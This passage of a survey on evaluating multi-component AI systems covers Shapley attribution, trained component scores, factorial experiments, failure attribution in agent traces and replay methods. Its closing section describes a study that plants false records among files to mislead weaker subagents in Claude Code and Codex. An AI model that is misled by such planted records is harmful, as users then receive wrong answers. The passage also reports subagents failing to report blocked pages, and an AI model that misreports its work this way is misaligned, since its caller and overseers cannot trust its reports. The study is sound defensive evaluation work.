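On mathematics problems, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in all four modules raised accuracy from 18.0% to 57.2%. On a flight-booking task, the same change lowered it from 19.9% to 1.6%. To locate the damage, Yang and colleagues calculated each module's Shapley value, a weighted average of the change that the module's new model makes across all combinations of the others:

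$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of four modules, and $v(S)$ is the success rate when only the modules in $S$ use the new model. For flight booking, the larger model had a value of +0.089 in the reasoning module and −0.275 in the action module, which turns decisions into concrete steps. Upgrading only the reasoning module would probably have worked better than upgrading all four.

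Yang and colleagues also repeated one task with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the default model, which gives a rough test of LLMSelector's first condition. Any two test models kept the same order in 92% of comparisons for the reasoning module and 86% for action, but only 72% for planning and 58% for reflection. Chance would give 50%. The reflection module had very little effect on success, so its rankings may have been mostly noise. The condition held fairly well for reasoning and action, the two modules that mattered most.

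### Component scores trained on system results

Instead of assuming that a component's score agrees with the system's result, a developer can train a score to agree with it. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, do this for every component they want to improve:

1. Run the system up to the component and save everything so far.
2. Draw two different outputs from the component.
3. Run the rest of the system several times with each output, and average the final results.
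4. Train a small language model to give a higher score to the output with the better average.

If $r_k$ is the trained score for component $k$, $x$ its input, and $y$ and $y'$ two possible outputs, the goal is that

$$r_k(x, y) \ge r_k(x, y') \;\Rightarrow\; E[R \mid y] \ge E[R \mid y']$$

where $R$ is the result of the whole system. The developer can then improve each component against its own score, with far fewer complete runs.

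Across five systems, Optimas beat the best competing method by a relative average of 11.9%. For example, accuracy on medical questions rose from 57.5% to 69.1%, and accuracy on product recommendations rose from 21.2% to 24.2%. DSPy, a widely used tool for tuning prompts, lowered recommendation accuracy to 18.2%.

The trained scores picked the output that led to the better system result 78% of the time. GPT-4o, given 20 examples, did so 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. This is in some tension with LLMSelector, which relies on a language model to judge components, but the two jobs differ. LLMSelector's diagnoser has the right answer to the whole task and judges whether a component did its part, whereas GPT-4o had to predict which of two outputs would serve the later components better. I expect GPT-4o's job to be much harder, since a good output can still suit the next component badly.

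Trained scores go out of date when another component changes, because the component they score then gets different inputs and its outputs have different effects downstream. Wu and colleagues therefore keep retraining the scores on small new samples and accept a change only if it improves the whole system on a validation set. Trained scores also reproduce quirks of the system test. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two Wikipedia passages, the trained score was higher for short outputs because the final measure penalised extra words. If the answer key for the library question were just "12.5%", training the page reader on such a score could make it leave out the footnote.

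### Changing several components together

Testing one change at a time can miss improvements that need two changes. Suppose a developer has a new page reader that reports footnotes and a new caller that passes them on to the user. On questions where a footnote matters, the assistant's invented success rates are:

| | Old caller | New caller |
|---|---|---|
| Old page reader | 50% | 51% |
| New page reader | 52% | 80% |

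Tested separately, the new reader adds two points and the new caller adds one, so the developer might reject both. Together they add 30. The *interaction* is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't account for:

$$80 - 52 - 51 + 50 = 27$$

A *factorial experiment* measures interactions by testing every combination of versions. Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, describe software for running such experiments and try it on a system that answers HotpotQA questions from a collection of about 500 passages. They varied three factors:

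- **Retrieval:** no passages, the two closest passages, or two passages that a language model picked from the closest twelve.
- **Answering model:** Gemma 3 4B, gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b.
- **A dummy step called "finalize":** on or off. Both settings return the answer unchanged, so its true effect is zero.

This makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 configurations. Each answered the same 50 questions, and a separate language model graded the 900 answers from 0 (wrong) to 2 (fully correct). On a sample of 61 answers, its grades agreed closely with those of two human experts.

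To separate the effects, CAFE is designed to fit a mixed-effects model:

$$Y = \mathbf{z}_c^\top \boldsymbol{\beta} + u_x + \varepsilon$$

$Y$ is the grade, $\mathbf{z}_c$ records which versions configuration $c$ uses, and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ contains the effects of the factors and their interactions. $u_x$ accounts for differences in question difficulty, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation. In this experiment the software couldn't estimate $u_x$ reliably, so it used a simpler analysis without random effects instead. It also gave a warning that the p-values were unstable, so the effect sizes are better evidence than their statistical significance.

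The measure of size is partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors' contributions are set aside. It was 0.228 for retrieval, 0.052 for the answering model and 0.019 for the interaction between them (p = 0.002). The dummy step came out at zero, as it should. The average grades, combined over the dummy step's two settings, show the interaction:

| | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
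|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Two closest passages | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.61 |
| Two passages picked by a model | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.78 |

Moving from the smallest model to the largest adds 0.77 points without retrieved passages but only 0.19 with the best retrieval, since even a small model can find an answer in the text it is given. A developer who tested one change at a time would see only one of these gains, depending on the starting system, and would not know that the gain could differ. Adding the separate gains from the best retrieval and the largest model to the weakest system's grade would predict a grade of 2.36 on a scale that ends at 2.

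The ranking of the factors also depends on which versions the experiment includes. Retrieval has by far the largest effect, mainly because one version supplies no passages. Among the configurations that supply passages, better retrieval adds about 0.22 points and the largest model adds about 0.25 over the smallest, so the two matter about equally.

The dummy step also shows how much grades vary by chance. Its two settings amount to repeats of the same configuration, yet their average grades differed by up to 0.08, so the 0.03-point difference between the two best combinations in the table could easily be chance. Lukassen and colleagues also shuffled the grades at random 500 times, which removes all real effects. The software reported a significant effect 4.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

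### When separate effects are enough

Interactions between components aren't always important enough to justify measuring them. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five additions to a language model: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on HotpotQA, tool use alone scored 0.233 over ten repeats, while all five together scored 0.177.

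Even so, a formula that summed a separate effect for each addition explained 91.6% of the variation between the 32 combinations. Including every pairwise interaction made predictions for left-out combinations worse. Much of the fit comes from tool use, which separated the good combinations from the bad ones almost by itself. The separate effects were also good enough for choosing a system. Combining the three additions with positive average effects (tool use, structured reasoning and reflection) gave a score of 0.220, too close to 0.233 to tell apart.

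The formula applies to only one model. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the score by 0.072 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and raised it by 0.072 with the 70-billion-parameter one, though each figure comes from a single run. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the additions beyond tool use made almost no difference. A developer who changes the caller's model should therefore measure the effects again.

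### Retrieval scores and answer quality

There is plenty of evidence from search components on whether component scores track system results, because researchers can score both the passages a search returns and the answers a model writes from them. A common component score is recall, the share of relevant documents that the search finds.

Better search often produces better answers. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, replacing BM25, a keyword search method, with a stronger retriever raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1%. The same replacement helped some models much more than others, and it more than doubled the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) reports that adding a reranker to keyword search raised a gpt-oss-20b agent's recall by 16% and its accuracy by 20%, both in relative terms.

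Improving a component can also fail to improve the system's answers. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on a small local model. Two upgrades made its search much more precise, but the answers got no better. The small model often declined to give specific guidance and told the user to see a doctor, regardless of which passages the search returned.

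The best retriever for one system may not be the best for another. In *SAGE* (2026), BM25 did markedly better than neural retrievers on short questions when the agent was SearchR1-32B, the reverse of the result in *BrowseComp-Plus*. The agents, questions and documents all differed, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

Correlations between search scores and answer quality range from weak to fairly strong. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) found a correlation of nearly 0.7 between one retrieval measure and people's ratings of the answers. In *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026), recall explained only 8.5% of the variation in answer quality on HotpotQA (a correlation of about 0.3). Checking whether the answer appeared in the text that the model finally received raised this to 25.7%. Even when the search was perfect, the next step dropped the answer in 27% of cases because it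 had to fit the passages into a limited space.

Recall also doesn't measure the effect of irrelevant passages retrieved alongside the relevant ones. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) compared sets of passages that would get the same score on standard search measures, and found that answer accuracy differed by up to 9 points depending on how distracting the irrelevant passages were.

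A component score is more useful if the tester scores the output that the next component receives. For the page reader, that is the reply the caller receives, after any truncation or added warnings.

### Component scores or whole-system scores

Researchers disagree about which kind of score evaluators should focus on. Gorinova and colleagues at the software company Tessl argue that evaluators of coding agents rely too heavily on whole-system scores and should also test components separately. One task can take hours and yields little more than a pass or a fail, which doesn't show what to fix. People also tend to credit the score to the model alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 58.0% to 79.8% on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, depending on the software around it.

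In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They argue that isolating the core model is becoming impractical, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may not separate cleanly. A score for the model alone also wouldn't represent what users get. They say it is "absolutely critical" to test a system on the important workflows before deploying it for a particular purpose. One drawback they acknowledge is that if a system can search the web, a test of its memory for historical events measures its searching instead.

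The two sides agree more than their emphasis suggests. Gorinova and colleagues accept that whole-system scores reflect real use, and they compare the two kinds of test to unit and integration tests in ordinary software, where engineers use both. Burnell and colleagues say narrower tests can help explain failures. They disagree mainly about whether the parts can be separated, which depends on who is testing. The developer of the research assistant can replace its page reader, but a customer of a closed product usually can't.

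Substitution measures how a component affects the whole system's results, but it needs many complete runs. CAFE's small experiment took 900. If each had been a one-hour coding task, running them one after another would have taken more than five weeks. Testing components separately first can reduce the number of candidates. A developer with ten possible page readers might test them all on saved requests and put the best three into the full assistant. A reader that scored badly is also worth including, to check that the component test isn't ruling out readers that work well with this caller.

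## Finding which component caused a failure

Substitution across a whole test set shows how much a component matters on average. But a developer often starts with one bad answer and wants to know which component caused it, and at which step. Researchers call this problem *attribution*.

The failed library run has six steps:

1. The caller asks the page reader for total loans in 2024 and 2025.
2. The page reader returns the two totals without the footnote about e-book renewals.
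3. The calculator returns 0.125.
4. The caller asks the claim checker whether loans rose 12.5%.
5. The claim checker returns "Supported."
6. The caller tells the user that loans rose by 12.5%.

### Two definitions of the cause

Most researchers look for the *decisive error*, the mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, used this definition for Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs. Let $\Omega$ be 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the run in which someone corrects step $t$ and the system then redoes everything after it. Several steps may qualify, so the definition takes the earliest:

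$$t_{\text{decisive}} = \min\{t : \Omega(\tau^{(t)}) = 1\}$$

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest step after which success was no longer possible. If $\tau_{\le t}$ is the run up to and including step $t$, and $\tau'$ is any way the system could continue from there, then

$$t_{\text{inevitable}} = \min\{t : \Omega(\tau_{\le t} \oplus \tau') = 0 \text{ for every } \tau'\}$$

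In the library run, every step except step 3, the calculator's, satisfies the condition in the first formula. The caller could have asked at step 1 whether the two totals count the same things, and the page reader could have mentioned the footnote at step 2. The caller could have sent the checker a more precise question at step 4, the checker could have objected at step 5, and a corrected answer at step 6 is a success by definition. Step 1 is the earliest of these five steps, so the failure is attributed to the caller.

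Under the second formula, the cause is the last step, step 6. The caller could have reopened the report even after the checker returned "Supported", so success was possible until the caller answered. But Chen and colleagues add a rule that when a component meant to catch a mistake misses it, the miss is the cause. Here, that is the checker's miss at step 5. This rule doesn't fit well with their formula, because a missed check doesn't make failure certain while the caller can still reopen the report.

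None of these answers identifies the page reader as the cause, although the reader left out the footnote. A contract specifying what the reader must return can settle the dispute. If it requires the reader to include any note that changes an answer's meaning, the caller's narrow question was not a mistake, and the first mistake is the reader's reply at step 2.

### Why several steps can qualify

In many failed runs, no step before the end makes failure unavoidable. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for such a step in 596 failures on customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. After each change the agent made to the database, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. Only 66 of the failures (11.1%) contained a change that ruled this out. In the rest, the agent stopped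 while it could still have succeeded. The share of failures with such a change depends on the agent and the task. It was zero for one model on the airline tasks and 87.4% for another on telecom support. An assistant that only reads pages and answers questions changes nothing in the world, so it can still succeed until it answers.

A failed run often has more than one decisive error. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives the example of an agent that skips a company's refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund would repair the run.

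Runs can also contain several separate mistakes. Naagarajan and Streif count more than one annotated error in 81.1% of the 143 traces in TRAIL, another collection, with an average of about four. Treating the earliest mistake as the cause isn't always right either. An agent may waste steps early and later misread a question, and *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) attributes the failure to the wasted steps only if they plausibly prevented the agent from avoiding the later mistake.

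Experts also disagree about which steps in a failed run were faulty. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they considered faulty in 289 failed runs. They differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of a good run. For instance, one expected the system to search the web first, while another thought it was fine to start by writing code.

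### Three ways to search a trace

Reading traces by hand is slow, so the Who&When study tested whether language models could do it. Its failures came from systems in which several agents work together. Of the 184 runs, 126 came from teams that software had assembled automatically and 58 from Magentic-One, a system that people had designed by hand. The study compared three ways of searching:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names a component and a step.
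- **Step by step:** the model reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it judges to be the decisive error.
- **Halving:** the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

Finding an error by repeatedly halving the log takes few decisions (six for 64 steps), but each decision depends on the error lying clearly in one half. The library run doesn't meet this condition, because the reader's omission is in the first half and the missed check is in the second.

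*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compiles results for these methods and later ones, all obtained without giving the model the right answer to the original task. The table shows the percentage of attributions that were correct. CHIEF and EMFA are 2026 methods.

| Method | Component, hand-designed | Step, hand-designed | Component, automatic | Step, automatic |
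|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| All at once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Step by step | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| Halving | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |
| CHIEF | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

Reading everything at once identified the right component about half the time. All three original methods were poor at finding the step that caused the failure, and did worse than a random choice on the automatically assembled teams. The best step accuracies in the original study were somewhat higher, at 25.5% for the automatically assembled teams and 8.8% for the hand-designed one. But always naming the last step would have been right about 12% of the time on the hand-designed team.

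### Methods and benchmarks from 2026

EMFA, the method that Liao and colleagues developed, models how an error spreads:

1. It finds the step at which the wrong answer appeared.
2. It turns the log into a graph that records which steps used information from which others.
3. It works backward from the wrong answer to find the steps that fed into it, then forward to mark where a deviation entered, where later steps passed it on and where one corrected it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress.
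4. It selects up to four candidate steps.
5. It asks a language model which candidate's repair would have prevented the failure.

Removing EMFA's search for spreading errors cut step accuracy on the hand-designed system from 32.8% to 1.7%, and removing its search for loops cut step accuracy on the automatically designed ones from 50.0% to 33.3%. The last stage gives only a model's opinion, because EMFA never reruns the system to test it. EMFA did best with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and worse with the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.5, so its scores may depend on how well its prompts suit a particular model.

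Other methods train a small model to find the failure. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.0% accuracy in identifying the faulty component and 63.3% in identifying the faulty step on the TracerTraj dataset, compared with 59.8% and 20.5% for reading all at once. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) describes a method that generates no text and takes 79% less time than the fastest method based on a language model. These systems need little compute to run, but they need labelled failures for training. *AgenTracer* (2026) produced TracerTraj's labels by replaying failed runs with corrections and by planting faults in successful runs. A model trained on planted faults may partly learn features that are specific to them.

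Planting faults has the advantage that the cause of each failure is known. To produce its 12,326 failed runs, *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful run up to some step, inserts one error and lets the system continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the dataset, the benchmark keeps only the errors that turned success into failure. Each run therefore has one tested cause, whereas natural failures often have several.

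Root causes are still hard to find in long natural traces. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 such traces, and all six methods tested on it scored lower than they did on Who&When. They correctly identified the exact root cause less than a quarter of the time.

Some researchers no longer ask methods to identify a single faulty step. Jiang and colleagues allow a trace to have several faulty components, each with several faulty steps, though their headline scores are for one component and one step. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores how well a method ranks the candidates when a trace has several causes. In and colleagues rank steps by the share of experts who marked them. They found that sampling a model several times on the same trace recovers many of the experts' different views. They attribute much of the poor performance on earlier benchmarks to answer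 keys that accept only one step.

Naagarajan and Streif's results support part of that complaint. When an agent gives up with the goal still reachable, no step made failure inevitable, so their labels mark the point where it gave up. On three of their sets of failures, always naming the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time. Language models that read the runs scored lower than this, partly because some, such as GPT-4o, tended to pick an early root cause. When the researchers explained the labelling convention to another model, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. A method's score can depend as much on whether it follows the labellers' convention as on how well it analyses the run. On failures with a confirmed point of no return, naming the last step did little better than chance.

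### What the caller's log leaves out

All of these methods need a trace, and the caller's log is a poor one because it lacks the tool's prompt, the text the tool's model read and any steps a subagent took. Developers need these details to choose the right repair. If the program cut off the library's footnote, the developer should raise the length limit, but if the tool's model received the footnote and didn't use it, the tool needs a better prompt or model.

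Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures from two multi-agent systems and one coding agent, to measure how much gaps in the record hinder the search for a failure's cause. A program placed between the systems and their language models recorded every request and response. The researchers then asked a model to find the cause of each failure with different parts of the record missing. The model could browse the trace and was given the correct answer to each task.

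| What the model could read | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Each component's outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Everything except the components' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Everything except the system's description and settings | 57% | 23% |
| The full trace | 66% | 30% |

Full traces raised step accuracy by 13 points, a relative increase of about three-quarters. The inputs mattered most, because without them a reader can't tell whether a component ignored a fact or never received it. Chen and colleagues also reviewed the Who&When cases, which record only outputs, and judged that at least 21% contained too little information to attribute the failure reliably.

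A caller's log can contain less than the sparsest trace in that experiment, which still included every component's messages. If a subagent takes twenty steps, the caller's log has only the last message. A search limited to that log can't find the faulty step inside the subagent, and may trace the failure to the caller because it acted on a bad reply. Chen and colleagues also found that roughly half of the failures came from components that deal with websites, files and other outside systems. Developers often give those jobs to model-backed tools.

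To trace a failure to a component, evaluators can log each tool's model version, prompt, inputs, steps and errors under the identifier of the call that started it. These logs also record blocked pages, which subagents often fail to report. Even with this information, the model identified the step that caused the failure in fewer than one case in three. The labels are part of the problem, because the experts who labelled the failures agreed only moderately on which step was at fault before they discussed the difficult cases.

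Letting the investigating model run code and tests can also help. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), a model judged whether failures on software tasks were caused by the agent or by a defect in the task. With a sandbox to run them in, GPT-5.2 Codex agreed with people nearly as closely as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.833 versus 0.929, where 1 is perfect agreement). Other models benefited less from the sandbox, and weaker ones tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task.

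If another company runs the tool, the developer may never see how it works internally. The developer can still find out whether the tool's reply caused the failure, but not why the tool gave that reply.

### Replaying from the disputed step

The way to find out is to change the reply and run the rest again. One replay isn't enough, because a caller that failed the first time may succeed the second time with no help. The comparison has four steps:

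1. Restore the system to the moment just before the disputed reply.
2. Insert the original reply, let the system finish, and repeat this $k$ times.
3. Do the same with the corrected reply.
4. Subtract the first success rate from the second.

Canale and Soulis use this method to score diagnoses of failed runs, with $k = 5$. If $s_{\text{corrected}}$ of the $k$ continuations with the corrected action succeed, and $s_{\text{original}}$ of the $k$ with the original action, the effect of the correction is

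$$\frac{s_{\text{corrected}}}{k} - \frac{s_{\text{original}}}{k}$$

The second term is the control. Canale and Soulis collected 62 failed runs in a simulated back office for an online shop. When they restarted these runs at random steps with the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the control, all of these successes would be credited to the diagnosis, even if it were worthless.

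Thirteen models were asked to read each failed run, choose one step and replace one action. In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine models corrected the email at step 43, and for seven of them the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five with the original email. Three other models chose step 34 and made the agent look up an order. Success rose from none to three in five for two of them, and to one in five for the third, which had picked a different order. The remaining model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed a refund at step 42. The agent then failed every time, though it had succeeded three times in five with the original refund. An answer key with a single step would not have shown that both step 34 and step 43 were useful places to intervene.

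The best model's corrections raised success by 51.3 points on average, though the differences between models were too small to establish a ranking. For five of the 62 failures, no model found a correction that worked, possibly because some runs contain several independent mistakes. Always choosing the last step scores well against some answer keys but did poorly here. When the researchers forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last action, the average gain from its corrections fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

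A developer who has no corrected reply can rerun the step instead. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) has the same model make the same decision many times and measures how the results change. Every later step also runs again, so a harmless early step can seem important merely because rerunning it gives the step that actually failed another chance to succeed. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which rerunning still clearly changes the result. This method can't detect a consistent fault. If the page reader leaves out the footnote every time, rerunning it has no effect, although correcting its reply would.

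### Whether the replay matches the original run

Replays are informative only if the restored system behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with a scripted agent that used no language model and whose tools failed at random. They saved the state of 24 runs, restored each several times and compared what followed. The restored copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

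The saved state had left out the position of the random number generator, and the differences disappeared once the researchers restored it. This test shows that comparing restored copies with each other isn't a sufficient check, but it doesn't show that poor restoration leads to wrong attributions, because the final results were the same anyway. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing the copies with the original run and publishing the rate of agreement, which none of the replay methods they examined had done. Canale and Soulis come close, since their software repeats every recorded action and confirms that each result is identical before it makes a change.

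More replays don't solve this problem. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out that averaging reduces random noise but generally can't remove a systematic shift. Restarting the whole task isn't enough either, because later steps may then differ for reasons unrelated to the change (*Beyond Skill Evolution*, 2026). For the page reader, the developer also needs a saved copy of the report.

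Replaying is harder if the mistake changed something outside the conversation. If an agent has already sent a wrong refund and the developer corrects only the record of that step, the account will still show the wrong refund. The developer has to restore the account as well. Shah's method uses simulated tools in place of real ones with side effects.

### A worked example with two faulty replies

Suppose the developer replays the library run from just before the page reader's reply. The reader's reply is either the original or a corrected one that includes the footnote. When the caller later consults the claim checker, the verdict comes either from the checker as usual or from a person who has read the report. An answer counts as a success if it tells the user that the 2025 figure includes renewals. The success rates are invented:

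| | Checker's own verdict | Corrected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original reply from the reader | 10% | 70% |
| Corrected reply from the reader | 75% | 95% |

Correcting only the reader adds 65 points, and correcting only the checker adds 60. Correcting both adds 85 points, less than the 125-point sum of the separate gains, because either correction alone is usually enough to get the information about the renewals to the caller.

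The Shapley value, which the previous section used for modules, divides the 85 points between the two. It averages the gain from each correction over the two orders in which the developer could make them:

$$\phi_{\text{reader}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(75 - 10) + (95 - 70)\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}(65 + 25) = 45$$

$$\phi_{\text{checker}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(70 - 10) + (95 - 75)\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}(60 + 20) = 40$$

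The shares add up to 85, so no part of the improvement counts twice. Shah tested the same averaging on an artificial run that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The averaging gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step about zero. The total was 0.909, close to the correct 0.91. Looking at one step at a time had counted part of the effect twice.

### The cost of replays

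With 20 replays for each of the four combinations, the example takes 80 runs. That is enough to show that both replies matter, since the 95% margin of error on the reader's 65-point gain is about 23 points, but far too few to show that the reader matters more than the checker. With two components, the Shapley shares differ by the same amount as the results of the two single corrections, here $75 - 70 = 5$ points. The developer would need about 610 replays of each single correction to distinguish that difference from zero.

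The number of combinations doubles with each added component. Adding the caller's question as a third possible cause makes eight combinations, or 160 runs. Ten components make 1,024 combinations, or more than 20,000 runs. Shah reduces the number of runs by sampling random orders of the components within a fixed budget, which makes the shares less precise.

Diagnosing a failure takes more computing power when runs are long. Each diagnosis in Canale and Soulis's benchmark took up to ten continuations, and the failed runs averaged 66 steps. The benchmark used small models as the agents because the largest ones would have needed 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

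One way to run fewer replays is to have a model read the full trace and pick a few likely causes, then replay only those. Chen and colleagues tried this on TraceElephant, where it raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% and barely changed component accuracy. The gain was small, but the answer key consisted of expert judgements, so finding a different repair that worked in replay would have counted as an error.

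### Choosing what to fix

Shapley shares are a fair way to divide credit, but an engineer can't choose a repair from them alone. Compare the library run with an invented failure in which each of two mistakes is enough to spoil the answer:

| | Library run | Two mistakes that each spoil the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither corrected | 10% | 10% |
| Reader corrected | 75% | 10% |
| Checker corrected | 70% | 10% |
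| Both corrected | 95% | 95% |
| Reader's share | 45 points | 42.5 points |
| Checker's share | 40 points | 42.5 points |

The shares are almost the same in the two runs, but the engineer should respond differently to each. In the library run, repairing either component recovers most of the loss, so it makes sense to start with the easier repair. In the other run, repairing only one component achieves nothing, so the engineer needs to repair both. This difference is visible in the four success rates but not in the averages, so a report on a failure should include the rates.

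The rates also come from perfect corrections to a single run. A new prompt might make the page reader mention most footnotes but not all. A stricter checker might catch this omission but also reject good answers elsewhere. Before choosing a repair, the engineer needs to know how often each fault occurs in other failed runs. After making it, the engineer needs to rerun the whole test set.

If the engineer repairs the page reader first and the repair works as well as the corrected reply did, the assistant succeeds 75% of the time on this question. Repairing the checker can then add at most about 20 points, which is half the checker's Shapley share and a third of what repairing it first would have added.

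## Whether safe components make a safe system

AI companies publish safety results for their models, such as how often false or malicious text in a file misleads them. Even if a caller is well tested, its results may not apply to an assistant built on it. When a page reader or a subagent does the reading, the model that receives the false text is often smaller and cheaper than the caller.

### A false record among the files

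Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested this in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. They wrote 180 questions about facts from fictional stories, each with two possible answers, and stored the facts in a folder of files. Then they added a false record that supported the wrong answer and left the genuine record in place. The false record carried signs that would let a careful reader recognise it. A run counted as a failure if the system answered correctly without the false record but gave the wrong answer with it.

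The strong model was Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The weaker models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model first read the files alone. The strong model then worked as a caller that had to have a subagent read them. The subagent was either the weaker model or another copy of the strong one. In Claude Code, the researchers enforced this by removing the caller's file tools. Codex has no such setting, so they instructed the caller to delegate.

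They tried several types of false record, labelled here by letter. They ran all four arrangements for three combinations of product and record type. The table shows failures out of 180.

| | Strong model alone | Weak model alone | Strong caller, weak subagent | Strong caller, equally strong subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, type A | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, type B | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
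| Codex, type A | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

When the folder held no false record, delegating to the weaker model caused no failures on any of the 180 questions in either product. The false record alone didn't cause failures either, so they occurred only when a weaker model read a false record.

A safety result for the strong model would have been badly misleading here. It would have predicted one failure on type B records in Claude Code, but the system had 75.

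### Whether the weakest model sets the rate

The paper's title suggests that a system fails about as often as its weakest model. Two of the three cases fit that claim. In one, the system failed on 20 questions and the weak reader alone failed on 22. In the other, the system failed on 44 and the weak reader on 58. Both differences could be chance. In the third case, the system failed on 75 questions and the weak reader on 136, a gap of 34 percentage points, which is too large to be chance. In all three cases, the system did worse than the strong model alone and no worse than the weak one.

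Even where the totals were close, the system and the weak reader often failed on different questions.

| | System's failures where the weak reader had failed alone | System's failures where the weak reader had been right alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, type A | 5 of 22 (23%) | 15 of 158 (9%) |
| Claude Code, type B | 57 of 136 (42%) | 18 of 44 (41%) |
| Codex, type A | 20 of 58 (34%) | 24 of 122 (20%) |

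On type B, knowing that the weak reader had failed a question did not help predict whether the system would fail it too. Codex was the only case where the overlap in failures exceeded chance, and the excess was small (p = 0.04).

Some of the mismatch is ordinary variation between runs. When Wang and Mannby measured the same question twice under the same conditions, the two results disagreed 13% of the time on average. The weak reader and the system disagreed on 18%, 34% and 54% of the questions in the three cases. The comparison is rough because the 13% average includes conditions where nearly every run ended the same way, but variation between runs probably doesn't explain the two larger figures.

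Input shift may explain some of the rest. A model tested on its own read the files and had to choose between two named answers, whereas a caller tended to ask its subagent to summarise the files. The weak model therefore had a somewhat different task in the system. Neither product lets a user rewrite the caller's request, so the researchers could give the subagent the same wording as the model tested on its own only in a small test program they wrote themselves.

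Testing the weak reader on its own gives a developer a rough idea of how often false records will mislead the system. The test can't identify which questions need extra checking, and in one case out of three its estimate was almost twice the actual rate.

### Where delegation made little difference

Wang and Mannby report that, on the types of record the strong models could handle, these models made two errors in 1,080 trials when they read the files themselves. They often failed on other types, so delegation could add fewer failures there. The table shows the remaining results for the two products, again out of 180.

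| | Strong model alone | Strong caller, weak subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, type C | 31 | 128 |
| Codex, type C | 172 | 180 |
| Codex, type B | 99 | 122 |
| Claude Code, type D | 175 | 173 |
| Codex, type D | 180 | 180 |
| Codex, type E | 0 | 0 |

Type D was type C without the signs that could give it away, so a careful reader had nothing to notice and every arrangement failed. Type E didn't mislead Codex in either arrangement, but in the researchers' own test program it misled systems with weak subagents in 553 of 900 trials. All the systems resisted records that openly gave the model instructions. There was also no gap in a code repository, where a single search could check a claim.

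Delegation was therefore most harmful when the strong model would have recognised a false record and the weak one didn't. The researchers designed their records to meet this condition, so the counts don't measure how often real files would cause the problem.

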